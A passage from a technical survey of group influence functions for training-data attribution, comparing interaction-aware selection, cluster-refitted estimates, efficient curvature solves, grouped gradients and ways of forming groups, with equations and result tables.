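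They first tried this with pools of 5,000 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, training a small network on subsets of different sizes. The interaction-aware method gave the lowest test loss at every size except the full pool, where all methods select the same images. Selection by additive influence did worse than random selection. At small sizes it picked images from only a few classes, so the network had no examples of the others. The interaction-aware subsets covered the classes as evenly as random ones.

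The larger experiment used about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 randomly chosen examples and used the fine-tuned model to compute influence scores. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool, to improve performance on that task's validation data. They then fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples.

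The table compares the method with random selection, additive influence, LESS, RDS+ and NV-Embed. LESS ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of the task. RDS+ and NV-Embed compare texts by their representations inside a language model. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | ECQA | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
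| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 90.03 | 56.46 | 77.50 | 69.85 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 88.72 | 48.66 | 77.38 | 69.52 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 90.11 | 62.11 | 77.40 | 71.19 | 76.73 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 88.70 | 52.19 | 75.14 | 70.88 | 57.60 | 61.09 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 89.01 | 53.94 | 75.13 | 71.75 | 76.52 | 61.82 |
| Interaction-aware | 52.69 | 30.94 | 90.44 | 63.43 | 79.39 | 71.17 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

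The interaction-aware method came first on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all seven. Additive influence did worse than random selection on six, although on three of those the difference was less than 1.5 points. More than two thirds of the gap between these two methods' averages comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The two methods that compare representations did best there. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because GSM8K problems are so uniform that finding near-identical examples in the pool works well.

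The AQuA scores are harder to interpret. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, yet LESS and NV-Embed scored below 9%. Scores this far below chance probably reflect a systematic bias toward certain wrong answers, which may have more to do with the format of the training examples than with mathematical ability.

The most informative comparison is between the last row and additive influence, because the two methods used the same starting model and gradients and differed only in the interaction terms. These terms added 9.5 points to the average and took about 50 seconds of extra computation per task. The result doesn't show that the terms are accurate, because any penalty for choosing similar examples would make the selection more diverse, and none of the other methods combined influence scores with a simple penalty of this kind.

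The greedy procedure also isn't guaranteed to find the best subset. For the related problem of finding the group whose removal changes a target most, Hu and colleagues prove that a greedy heuristic can fail because members can amplify or cancel each other's effects. Updating the scores after each choice accounts for some of these interactions, but it can't undo an early choice that turns out to be poor.

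### Other ways to account for interactions

*GRASP* (2026), a method for attributing behaviour to pretraining data, uses a simpler pair term. It replaces the curvature of the target with a single adjustable number and penalises two examples in proportion to the overlap between their parameter updates. The justification is a bound on how sharply the target can curve in any direction. The simplification avoids computing $H_f$, but the penalty does not depend on whether the target curves along the direction the two examples share, so it applies even when the target is straight in that direction and their effects add up.

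*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calculates interactions during training. Data Shapley values an example by its average contribution when added to different subsets of the other data. The second-order version includes a term for pairs of training points and needs two backpropagation passes per training step instead of the usual one. The method measures what examples contributed during one particular run, which isn't the same as estimating how the model would have turned out without them.

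Another approach is to learn from examples how to combine the members' contributions. The AirRep method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains an encoder that represents each training example as a vector, and an attention mechanism that combines the vectors of a group, so the weight of one member can depend on the others. Both are trained to rank automatically constructed subsets of the data correctly. A method trained this way can learn interactions that a second-order expansion leaves out, but learning to rank subsets doesn't by itself teach it how large the subsets' effects are.

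### The spread that a sum hides

A group can have an additive influence of zero either because none of its members matter or because large effects cancel out. Choi and colleagues describe this difference by treating the additive estimate as the centre of a cloud of points, one for each member.

Their method starts from the PBRF. Let $A = G + \delta I$ be the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and $\theta^s$ the trained parameters. For a group of $k$ examples, the additive estimate of the new parameters minimises the quadratic

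$$Q(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^s)^\top A\,(\theta-\theta^s) - g_W^\top(\theta-\theta^s).$$

Now give each member the point $\theta_i = \theta^s + kA^{-1}g_i$. This is where the influence formula would put the parameters if the group consisted of $k$ copies of example $i$. Choi and colleagues prove that

$$Q(\theta) = \frac1k\sum_{i\in W}\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_i)^\top A\,(\theta-\theta_i) + \text{constant}.$$

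This follows from expanding the square for one member. The part that depends on both $\theta$ and the member is $-k\,g_i^\top(\theta-\theta^s)$, and averaging it over the $k$ members gives the linear term in $Q$. Minimising $Q$ therefore finds the point with the smallest average squared distance to the points in the cloud, where $A$ determines how much each direction counts. That point is the mean of the cloud, which is the additive estimate.

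The average distance that remains at the mean is the Bregman information. (The squared distance weighted by $A$ is a Bregman divergence, hence the name.) Without the factor $k^2$, which depends only on the group's size, it is

$$B(W) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i\in W}(g_i-\bar g)^\top A^{-1}(g_i-\bar g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the members' mean gradient. This measures how much the members differ in their effects on all the parameters. For one target function, the projected version is

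$$B_f(W) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i\in W}\big(\mathcal{I}_f(i)-\bar{\mathcal{I}}_f\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{I}}_f$ is the members' mean influence. This is half the variance of their influence scores, so it requires almost no extra computation once one has the scores.

A group of two members with influences of $+3$ and $-3$ has a summed influence of 0 and projected information of $\tfrac14(9+9)=4.5$. Two members with no influence also have a sum of 0, but their projected information is 0.

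Choi and colleagues checked whether this spread predicts the error of the additive estimate, measured against the PBRF. They used a logistic regression on Dogfish, a multilayer network on MNIST and ResNet9 on CIFAR-10. For each model, they drew 100 random groups of 1% of the training data and chose 100 test examples. For each test example, they computed the Spearman correlation between projected information and squared error across the groups. The median correlation was 0.865 on Dogfish, 0.701 on MNIST and 0.525 on ResNet9. The full version, which ignores the target, had lower correlations on Dogfish (0.759) and MNIST (0.556), the two models where they compared the versions. The correlation weakened for larger groups, falling to between 0.12 and 0.15 on all three models when they removed half of the data.

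A high spread doesn't cause the additive estimate's error, though. The five identical points have the same influence, so their Bregman information is zero, yet the sum underestimates their effect by a factor of six. In random groups, a high spread probably means that the group includes a few examples with extreme influence, which often have high leverage too. Coherent groups may show the opposite pattern, because members that are more alike have a lower spread and more overlap in their curvature. A low Bregman information therefore doesn't show that the sum is accurate for a semantic group.

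### Refitting the weights of clusters

Choi and colleagues use the structure of the cloud to improve the estimate. They divide the group into clusters $W_1,\dots,W_c$ of members with similar gradients and compute the additive parameter change for each cluster, $\Delta_r = A^{-1}\sum_{i\in W_r}g_i$. These changes add up to the original estimate, however one divides the group. They then give each cluster a weight $\alpha_r$ and choose the weights that minimise

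$$\tfrac12\,\Delta_\alpha^\top(A - G_W)\Delta_\alpha - g_W^\top\Delta_\alpha, \qquad \Delta_\alpha = \sum_{r=1}^{c}\alpha_r\Delta_r,$$

where $G_W$ is the group's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix. The prediction for a target is $\sum_r\alpha_r\,\mathcal{I}_f(W_r)$. The weights don't depend on the target, so one set of weights serves every test example.

This objective accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed. Minimising it over all parameter changes would give a Newton step for the PBRF. Restricting the change to combinations of a few cluster directions reduces the final calculation to a system of $c$ equations. With one cluster, the solution is a weight of $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the group's share of the curvature along its own predicted parameter change. For the five identical points, this weight is 6, which gives the exact answer.

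One weight isn't enough when different parts of the group need different corrections. For example, the group that combined the five points with an unusual example had an additive influence of $+0.061$ but an actual effect of $-0.631$. The refitted estimates for this group are as follows.

| Estimate | Weight on the five points | Weight on the unusual example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
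| Additive | 1 | 1 | +0.061 |
| One cluster | 1.03 | 1.03 | +0.063 |
| Two clusters | 6 | 1.01 | −0.631 |
| Actual effect | | | −0.631 |

The unusual example's much larger gradient mostly determines the single weight, so the estimate still has the wrong sign. With two clusters, the five points get the large correction they need and the unusual example gets almost none.

Choi and colleagues call the full version of this calculation Joint E2. A simpler version, Intra E2, subtracts each cluster's curvature only along that cluster's own direction. It leaves out how removing one cluster's curvature changes the response to removing another, so each example needs one calculation instead of one for every cluster.

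They also simplified the clustering. The theorem's geometry calls for distances between gradients weighted by $A^{-1}$, which requires solving linear systems during the clustering. Euclidean clustering compares the raw gradients and uses $A$ only afterwards, to compute the parameter changes. For groups of 600 MNIST images, this cut the median clustering time from 59.4 seconds to 0.277 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy in the settings they compared. These times don't include the remaining steps, so the speedup for the whole estimate is smaller.

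### Results on random groups

The main experiments again used 100 random groups per model and compared predicted changes in test loss with those given by the PBRF. The table shows the median R-squared across test examples for Euclidean clustering. Choi and colleagues also tried removing the restriction to cluster directions on two of the models, and the last column shows those results.

| Model and share removed | Additive | One cluster | Joint E2, two clusters | Intra E2, two clusters | Unrestricted |
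|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| ResNet9, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.974 | |

On Dogfish, moving from one cluster to two raised the median R-squared from 0.891 to 0.945. The gain on ResNet9 was smaller, from 0.965 to 0.975. Most of the improvement over the plain sum on ResNet9 came from refitting a single weight, while on Dogfish the second cluster contributed more. Refitting mainly corrected the size of the predictions. It barely changed the order of the groups, since the additive estimate already had a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.984 on all three models.

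More clusters helped Joint E2 but not always Intra E2. On Dogfish, Joint E2 reached 0.983 with ten clusters. Intra E2 peaked at 0.950 with four and fell to 0.940 with ten, probably because smaller clusters leave out more of the overlap between members. When Choi and colleagues removed 30% of MNIST, Intra E2 with two clusters was slightly worse than a single refitted weight (0.962 against 0.964).

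The clusters could be very unequal in size. In one group of 6,000 MNIST images, one cluster contained three images and the other contained 5,997. The two clusters had roughly opposite patterns of influence across the ten digits. When Choi and colleagues left out the smaller cluster's contribution but kept the fitted weights, the median R-squared across all 100 groups fell from 0.995 to 0.636. A few unusual examples can evidently account for much of the difference between random groups.

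That result also shows why we can't conclude much from these experiments about coherent groups, which consist of many similar examples. The refitted weights ought to help with such groups, as they do with the five identical points, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

The choice of reference is the other major limitation. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that influence methods often disagree because they estimate different things, not only because their approximations are inaccurate. Two methods may assume different changes to the data or different ways for the model to respond. Refitting the cluster weights brings the estimate closer to the PBRF, but it can't reduce the gap between the PBRF and retraining. For the two neural networks, retraining 100 times would have taken much more computation and given noisier results. For Dogfish, a logistic regression on 1,800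 examples, retraining would have been easy and strengthened the evidence.

### Combining the two corrections

Heo and colleagues correct for the curvature of the target but keep the additive parameter change. Choi and colleagues correct the parameter change but treat the target as a straight line. These are the two causes of the Newton–influence gap, and correcting only one of them may leave most of the error in place. For the five identical points, with the loss on an identical test point as the target, the estimates are:

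| Estimate | Predicted rise in test loss |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.023 |
| With pair terms | 0.033 |
| With a refitted weight | 0.139 |
| With both | 0.486 |
| Actual effect | 0.486 |

The combination is exact here because both the training loss and the target are quadratic. It isn't guaranteed to be exact for neural networks, and Heo and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to combine their pair terms with Basu and colleagues' correction. That correction applies an approximate inverse Hessian twice, which can magnify errors in the approximation. Refitted cluster weights might be more stable, since they only rescale a few directions, but neither team has tested them with the pair terms.

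## Computing influence for many groups and large models

One can multiply out the additive estimate, $\nabla f^\top H^{-1} g_W$, from either end and get the same result, but the order largely determines how much compute it takes. The most compute-intensive step is a solve, which means computing $H^{-1}$ times a vector. Starting from the target, as in the earlier sections, takes one solve per target, however many groups there are. Starting from the group takes one solve per group and gives the predicted change in the parameters, which can be reused for every target. It therefore takes fewer solves to start from whichever there are fewer of, targets or groups. With 1,000 groups and ten targets, for example, starting from the targets takes ten solves instead of 1,000.

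Some calculations need a separate solve for every group. The pair terms, the Newton step, and recomputing a test loss at the predicted parameters all require each group's own parameter change. Cross-validation also needs one solve per group, because each group's self-loss is a separate target.

For a neural network, each solve can be slow. Koh and Liang used an iterative method called LiSSA. To multiply a vector $v$ by the inverse of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix $G + \delta I$, it starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

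$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(G + \delta I)\right) r_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant and each step estimates $G$ from a small batch of data. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to the answer. In a direction with curvature $c$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha c$. If $\alpha c$ is 0.5, the error halves every time. If it is 0.001, more than a third of the error remains after 1,000 steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often need thousands of steps.

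Stopping early mainly affects the directions in which the objective is nearly flat. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that leaving these directions out, by restricting the estimates to directions of high curvature, substantially lowers the linear datamodeling score.

### Approximating the curvature one layer at a time

Grosse and colleagues avoid the iterations by using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each has its own block of $G$. In a simple layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the derivatives with respect to its outputs. If these two vectors are statistically independent, the whole block is determined by two much smaller matrices, the inputs' covariance $C_{\text{in}}$ and the output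 derivatives' covariance $C_{\text{out}}$. To apply the inverse, one arranges the vector as a matrix $V$ with the shape of the layer's weights and computes

$$C_{\text{out}}^{-1}\, V\, C_{\text{in}}^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, while each of the two smaller matrices has a million. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions given by these two matrices but measures the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, without assuming independence. Damping then adds $\delta$ to each curvature value.

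EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once per model, after which each solve takes a few matrix multiplications. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that its estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did. With several targets, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA.

The method needs a lot of memory. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, it stores 5.25 extra numbers for each weight. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer-perceptron parts of their language models and treated the attention layers as fixed. A Newton step can't reuse the stored inverse, because removing a group changes both covariance matrices.

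### The cost of the training gradients

Once solves are fast, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus would be as expensive as pretraining itself, and a naive implementation would repeat this for every query. (A query here is a prompt and completion whose log-probability is the target.)

One way to reduce the computation is to select 10,000 candidate sequences per query by word overlap and compute gradients only for those. This is poorly suited to groups, because a group's influence is a sum over all its members, including the many that share no words with the query. A random sample from each group would be better, because scaling up the sample's total gives an unbiased estimate of the sum. The estimate could still be noisy if a few members have very large influence.

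The second way was to compute each training gradient once and use it for many queries. The queries' gradients, already multiplied by the inverse curvature, must then all stay in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part to a matrix of rank 32, which made room for hundreds of queries with negligible error. This works well for groups because one can keep a running total for each combination of query and group during the pass over the data. For 300 queries and 1,000 sources, that means storing only 300,000 numbers.

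If new queries keep arriving, it may be better to store information about the training data instead. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests storing compressed training gradients that already include the inverse curvature. Without compression, the gradients of a billion-parameter model for a million examples would take up two petabytes at two bytes per number. *LoRIF* treats storing or recomputing these gradients as a bottleneck separate from the curvature. But compression that discards the flat directions may lose accuracy, for the reason given above.

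### One gradient per group

If one chooses the groups in advance, there is no need to compute or store the members' gradients separately. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, make the group the unit before taking any gradient. They use the fact that a sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum:

$$\sum_{i\in W}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) = \nabla\sum_{i\in W}\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

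One backward pass over the whole group therefore gives $g_W$ directly. In their experiments, this took about as long as computing one example's gradient when the group fit in one batch. If the hardware can process $b$ examples at a time, the speedup grows with group size up to $b$ members and then levels off.

With influence functions, a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores. The same is true of TracIn, which does not use a Hessian.

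TRAK is different because it also uses the individual gradients to estimate the curvature. Ley and colleagues describe it as an influence function that uses the empirical Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, with randomly projected gradients and several models. Their group version replaces the individual gradients in that matrix with group gradients:

$$\hat F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top \quad\text{becomes}\quad \hat F_{\text{group}} = \sum_{W} g_W g_W^\top.$$

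The two matrices differ. Two examples in the same group with gradients of 1 and $-1$ contribute 2 to the first and nothing to the second, because their gradients cancel before squaring. Ley and colleagues expect the error to be small if the gradients within each group point the same way. But even a group of $k$ identical gradients contributes $k$ times as much to the second matrix as to the first. This only rescales the matrix if all the groups are the same size, but gives large groups too much weight if the sizes vary.

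#### Speed and accuracy

Ley and colleagues tested group sizes from 1 to 1,024 on four datasets: HELOC (credit applications), MNIST, CIFAR-10 and QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Grouping made attribution as much as 10 to 50 times faster, depending on the setting. With TracIn and groups of 1,024, attribution time fell from 311 to 6.6 seconds on MNIST and from 1,043 to 100 seconds on QNLI.

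To measure how much accuracy this loses, they mislabeled some training examples and checked the examples in order of score, lowest first. The table shows the area under the curve of the share of wrong labels found against the share of data checked. Checking in random order would score about 0.5. Running times in seconds are in brackets.

| Method and dataset | Single examples | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
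|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, MNIST | 0.637 (208) | 0.646 (56) | 0.650 (18) | 0.642 (8) | 0.529 (6) |
| TracIn, CIFAR-10 | 0.700 (558) | 0.702 (172) | 0.704 (59) | 0.705 (32) | 0.707 (24) |
| Influence with Fisher matrix, QNLI | 0.667 (2,207) | 0.695 (493) | 0.684 (187) | 0.605 (145) | 0.508 (135) |
| Influence with LiSSA, CIFAR-10 | 0.656 (835) | 0.657 (544) | 0.661 (468) | 0.678 (452) | 0.685 (447) |

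With groups of 256, detection was hardly better than chance on MNIST and QNLI, but it didn't get worse on CIFAR-10. Grouping made LiSSA less than twice as fast because it doesn't speed up the solve. TRAK scored close to 0.5 on nearly every dataset even for single examples, so its results are little help in judging the effect of grouping. Ley and colleagues suggest that ten models were too few for TRAK.

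Accuracy falls in the TracIn rows because all the members of a group get the same position in the ranking, so a few wrong labels can go unnoticed among many correct ones. Each group's score still equals the sum of its members' scores, so the loss doesn't affect someone who only wants the influence of each group. In the Fisher row, the change in the curvature matrix may also contribute to the loss.

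In a second test, they removed the most important 1% to 20% of the data and retrained the model. Test accuracy dropped by roughly the same amount whether they had ranked single examples or groups of up to 64.

In a third test, which removed the least important data, groups of 1,024 did much better than single examples. With TracIn and 75% of the data removed, test accuracy on MNIST was 96.1% for groups and 85.8% for single examples. On QNLI it was 83.3% and 46.4%. QNLI has two possible answers, so 46.4% is close to chance, and selecting single examples evidently left a very unrepresentative training set. Large groups may have done better only because they made the selection less precise. Ley and colleagues don't compare these results with random removal, which would have tested this explanation.

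None of the three tests compares the estimated effect of a group with the actual effect of removing it. For influence functions, the group version only computes the same additive estimate faster, so it has the same errors.

#### Which groups work best

Ley and colleagues compared four ways of forming groups:

- random assignment
- K-means clustering of the raw inputs
- K-means clustering of the trained model's hidden representations
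- K-means clustering of gradients with respect to the activations just before the final classification layer

K-means repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its cluster. The gradient clusters consistently worked best in the test that removes the most important data. On MNIST, they nearly matched the results for single examples in a small fraction of the running time.

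In the most important random group of 64, about half of the members had positive individual scores and half had negative ones, while in the most important gradient cluster of 64, all members had positive scores. Removing a mixed group takes out helpful and harmful examples together, which explains why random groups work poorly for finding the most valuable data.

The test favours gradient clusters because it gives better results to groups whose members have similar scores, and similar gradients produce similar scores. It doesn't show that people would find these groups meaningful. Clustering by gradient also requires a pass over the training data before the faster attribution can begin, though gradients for one layer's activations are much smaller than gradients for all the parameters.

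### Reusing solves for overlapping groups

The group version works best with a fixed division of the data. Someone who wants to study thousands of overlapping subsets would need a new gradient for each, and perhaps a new solve. Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, designed a method for this situation. It approximates the additive estimate of the parameter change and has four steps:

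1. Divide the training gradients into $c$ clusters of similar gradients and compute each cluster's mean gradient $\bar g_r$.
2. Solve once per cluster for $u_r = (G+\delta I)^{-1}\bar g_r$.
3. Store the results $u_1, \dots, u_c$.
4. For any subset $W$, count its members in each cluster and combine the stored results:

$$(G+\delta I)^{-1} g_W \;\approx\; \sum_{r=1}^{c} n_r(W)\, u_r,$$

where $n_r(W)$ is the number of members of $W$ in cluster $r$. Choi and colleagues also cluster gradients, but they do it to correct the additive estimate, whereas these clusters only save computation.

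The error has two sources. The solves may be inexact, which more iterations can fix, and the formula treats every gradient in a cluster as if it equalled the mean. With exact solves, the error is

$$(G+\delta I)^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}\left(g_i - \bar g_{r(i)}\right),$$

where $r(i)$ is the cluster that contains example $i$. Suppose a cluster has four examples with gradients of 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the mean is 2. The method estimates the summed gradient of any two of them as 4. That is correct for a subset with gradients of 1 and 3, but the two largest gradients sum to 6. For a subset that consists of whole clusters, the deviations sum to zero and there is no error.

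Positive and negative deviations often cancel in random subsets, but they may not in a coherent group. For example, if a cluster contains all the medical documents in a corpus, those about vaccines may all differ from the mean in the same way, and the error then grows in proportion to the number of documents. Using more clusters reduces this error but requires more solves.

Badó and Fenech tested the method on subsets of CIFAR-10 like those used for cross-validation, using one set of stored results for 150 subsets. The last column shows Spearman correlations, presumably with the estimates from separate solves.

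| Network | Separate solves | Clustered | Speedup | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 32.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 15.3× | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 11.7× | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 13.9× | 0.75 |

With 50 clusters, the correlation for ResNet-18 rose to 0.94. But if solves take up most of the time, doing 50 instead of 150 makes the calculation at most about three times as fast. A speedup of 13.9 corresponds to roughly 11 solves, so reaching that correlation on the deepest of the three networks would lose most of the speedup.

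The method saves more time when there are far more subsets. Suppose there are 10,000 subsets and 500 clusters, and each solve takes 13 minutes, about the average for LeNet in the table. Solving for every subset separately would take 90 days, while solving once per cluster would take four and a half. Each target then requires 500 dot products $\nabla f^\top u_r$ and at most 500 multiplications per subset. According to the summary of *Clustered Influence Functions*, answering a new query takes milliseconds.

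This comparison assumes that the calculation needs 10,000 solves. If all the subsets share the same ten targets, it can instead use one solve per target, which takes a little over two hours in total, plus the time to compute the training gradients. This also avoids clustering error. Clustering saves solves only when the targets outnumber the clusters, as in cross-validation, or when one needs the parameter changes themselves. The pair terms of Heo and colleagues require these changes, and the stored results could provide them.

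Storing the results is harder for large models. For 500 clusters and a billion parameters, they would take up two terabytes at four bytes per number. With EK-FAC, each solve is already fast, so there is also less to gain from avoiding it.

### Training an encoder to score groups

The methods so far compute the additive estimate or approximate it. AirRep, the trained encoder from *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, learns a score for a whole group from the results of actual training runs. If $e(x)$ and $e(z_i)$ are the encoder's vectors for the test example $x$ and a training example $z_i$, the score of a set $S$ is

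$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\, e(x)^\top e(z_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left|e(x)^\top e(z_i)\right|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp\left|e(x)^\top e(z_j)\right|}.$$

The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are largest for the members with the strongest relation to the test example, whether positive or negative, so irrelevant members dilute the score only slightly. Suppose a set has three members whose dot products with the test example are 3, 0 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.91, so the score is 2.73, while a plain average would be 1.

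To produce training data for the encoder, the researchers drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on each subset. They measured each fine-tuned model's loss on held-out examples, then trained the encoder to rank the subsets by this loss for each held-out example. Because two runs on similar data may differ only by chance, the researchers ignored pairs of subsets with nearly equal losses and gave more weight to pairs with larger differences.

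They evaluated the method on four instruction-tuning datasets excluded from the encoder's training data. Its average linear datamodeling score was 26.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), compared with 18.5 for LoGra, the best of the gradient-based methods. The improvement was largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses (46.1 against 26.8), and negligible on Tulu, a mixture of instruction data (15.1 against 14.9). Without the extra training on the fine-tuned models, the text encoder they started from averaged only 7.7, so most of the accuracy comes from that training.

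AirRep is about 80 times as fast as LoGra once trained, and its vectors take up about a fiftieth of the storage. These figures exclude the 10,000 fine-tuning runs, so AirRep saves compute overall only if people use the encoder often enough.

The score is difficult to interpret as group influence because it ranks sets by how well a model would do after training on them, whereas group influence concerns a model trained on all the other data. One could score the other data instead, but it would usually contain far more examples than the sets of 1,000 used in training.

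The score also ignores the size of the set. Because the weights always add up to 1, including every member twice leaves the score unchanged. This doesn't matter when every set has 1,000 examples, but it makes comparisons between a large source and a small one unreliable. Since the researchers trained the encoder on random subsets, its training may not have included any set missing a whole theme.

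### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid both the inverse Hessian and the individual training gradients. They start from the trained parameters and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. At each of the sampled parameter settings, they record the loss on every training example and the value of the target. The influence of removing example $i$ is the covariance between the two:

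$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{Bayes}}_f(i) = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\ell_i(\theta), f(\theta)\right).$$

If the target tends to be high when the loss on an example is high, fitting that example well helps keep the target low, so removing it should raise the target.

For a group, the method adds up the members' losses before taking the covariance, which gives the same result as adding up their individual influences. Once the losses are stored, any new group needs only additions. But the method still describes the effect of a small change in weight, so it doesn't correct the additive error. For the five identical points, sampling from the exact distribution gives a covariance of $-1/36$ between each point's loss and the parameter, for a total of $-0.139$, the same as the additive estimate.

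The method has no fitting stage and works with any differentiable model, but every sample requires a forward pass over all the training examples and queries. Kreer and colleagues recommend it for small numbers of queries and for attribution to individual tokens. For many queries about whole sequences, they consider EK-FAC more efficient, because it is fitted once and reused for every query. Sampling also introduces error, as the noisy steps may not explore the region around a neural network's parameters properly. There is no rigorous way yet to choose the strength of the pull or the amount of noise, both of which affect the measured influence.

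## Forming groups by source, similarity or effect

All of these calculations take the groups as given, but the choice of groups determines what the scores measure. Suppose a corpus comes from two websites, and on each site the medical pages have a total influence of +5 on some test loss and the recipes −5. Grouping by website gives both groups a score of 0, while grouping by subject gives the medical pages +10 and the recipes −10. These results don't conflict, because removing one website takes out different data than removing all the medical pages.

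The table lists the main options.

| Grouping | What goes in | What the group's score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded source or author | Metadata, such as a web address or a worker's ID | The effect of never having had that source |
| Shared input feature | A rule about the inputs, such as a keyword | The effect of losing every example that fits the rule |
| Embedding clusters | A vector for each example from some encoder | The effect of losing examples that look alike to that encoder |
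| Gradient clusters | Each example's loss gradient | The effect of losing examples that push the model the same way |
| Largest influence | Each example's influence on one target | The most that removing a given amount of data could do |

### Sources and input features

Grouping by source matches decisions people face, such as whether to license a publisher's archive or delete a user's posts, and it needs no model to define the groups. But a score near zero doesn't show that a source is irrelevant, because its helpful and harmful parts may cancel out or other sources may contain the same material.

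Source labels may also have little to do with how examples affect training, though they aren't meaningless. *GradientSpace* (2025) uses gradients to cluster instruction-tuning examples from finance, creative writing, mathematical reasoning and coding. The clusters cut across these domains. The characteristic words of one cluster include "function", "return", "price" and "calculate", which suggests a mix of coding and finance. Those of another are almost all finance words.

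A rule about the inputs is easy to state and check. Koh and colleagues built some of their groups this way, from examples with similar values of one feature. A keyword rule for vaccines will include pages that mention them only in passing and miss pages that call them jabs. A worse problem is that examples with one feature in common usually share others. An experiment in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this, though it was designed for another purpose. They trained a model to estimate age groups from bone x-rays, after adding an artificial mark to every training image from one of the five groups. Removing all the marked images would also remove every example of that age group, so the group's influence combines the effect of the mark with the effect of losing the class. Isolating the mark's effect would require erasing the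 mark and keeping the x-rays, and removal-based influence doesn't estimate the effect of that change.

### Clusters of embeddings

An embedding is a vector, such as the activations of a hidden layer, that an encoder computes for an example. Similar inputs tend to get nearby vectors, so clusters of embeddings often have a theme that a person can recognise. However, the encoder determines which inputs count as similar, and it may be a different network from the one under study.

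*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (Briq, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several methods predict the effect of removing such clusters. The models in the study generate faces by flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity for every point and every time $t$ between 0 and 1. Generation starts from random noise at $t=0$ and follows the velocities to a finished image at $t=1$. This all happens in a latent space, a compressed representation that a decoder turns back into pixels.

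Briq and colleagues divided a training set of 28,000 celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ into 12 clusters, using embeddings from the image encoder DINOv2. They chose a small number because the faces are not very diverse, and smaller clusters would have been hard to tell apart. For each cluster, they trained five models without it, using different random seeds. They generated images from the same starting noise with the model trained on all the faces and with each of these models, and measured how far the result moved in latent space. They treated the cluster whose removal moved an image furthest as the correct answer for that image.

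Their own method relies on an exact formula for the velocity field that minimises the training loss on a finite dataset:

$$v(x,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x,t)\,\frac{x_i - x}{1-t}, \qquad w_i(x,t) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - t\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is training image $i$ in latent space, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. Each training image pulls the current point towards itself, and those that fit it best pull hardest. A cluster's score is the total weight of its members, averaged over the path the trained network followed. This takes no retraining and no gradients, and scoring new clusters only requires regrouping the weights. However, a network that matched the formula exactly would only reproduce its training images, so the formula can't fully describe a network that generates new faces.

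A second version of the score measures how much deleting the cluster would change the velocity along the path. It takes more computation and performed about the same.

The baselines either choose the cluster whose centre is most similar to the generated image, according to DINOv2 or CLIP (an encoder trained on images and their captions), or use gradient similarity. The table gives the percentage of images for which each method found the correct cluster. The figures in brackets are average Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of all 12 clusters.

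| Method | DINOv2 latent space, one seed | DINOv2 latent space, five seeds | VAE latent space | CLIP clusters, one seed |
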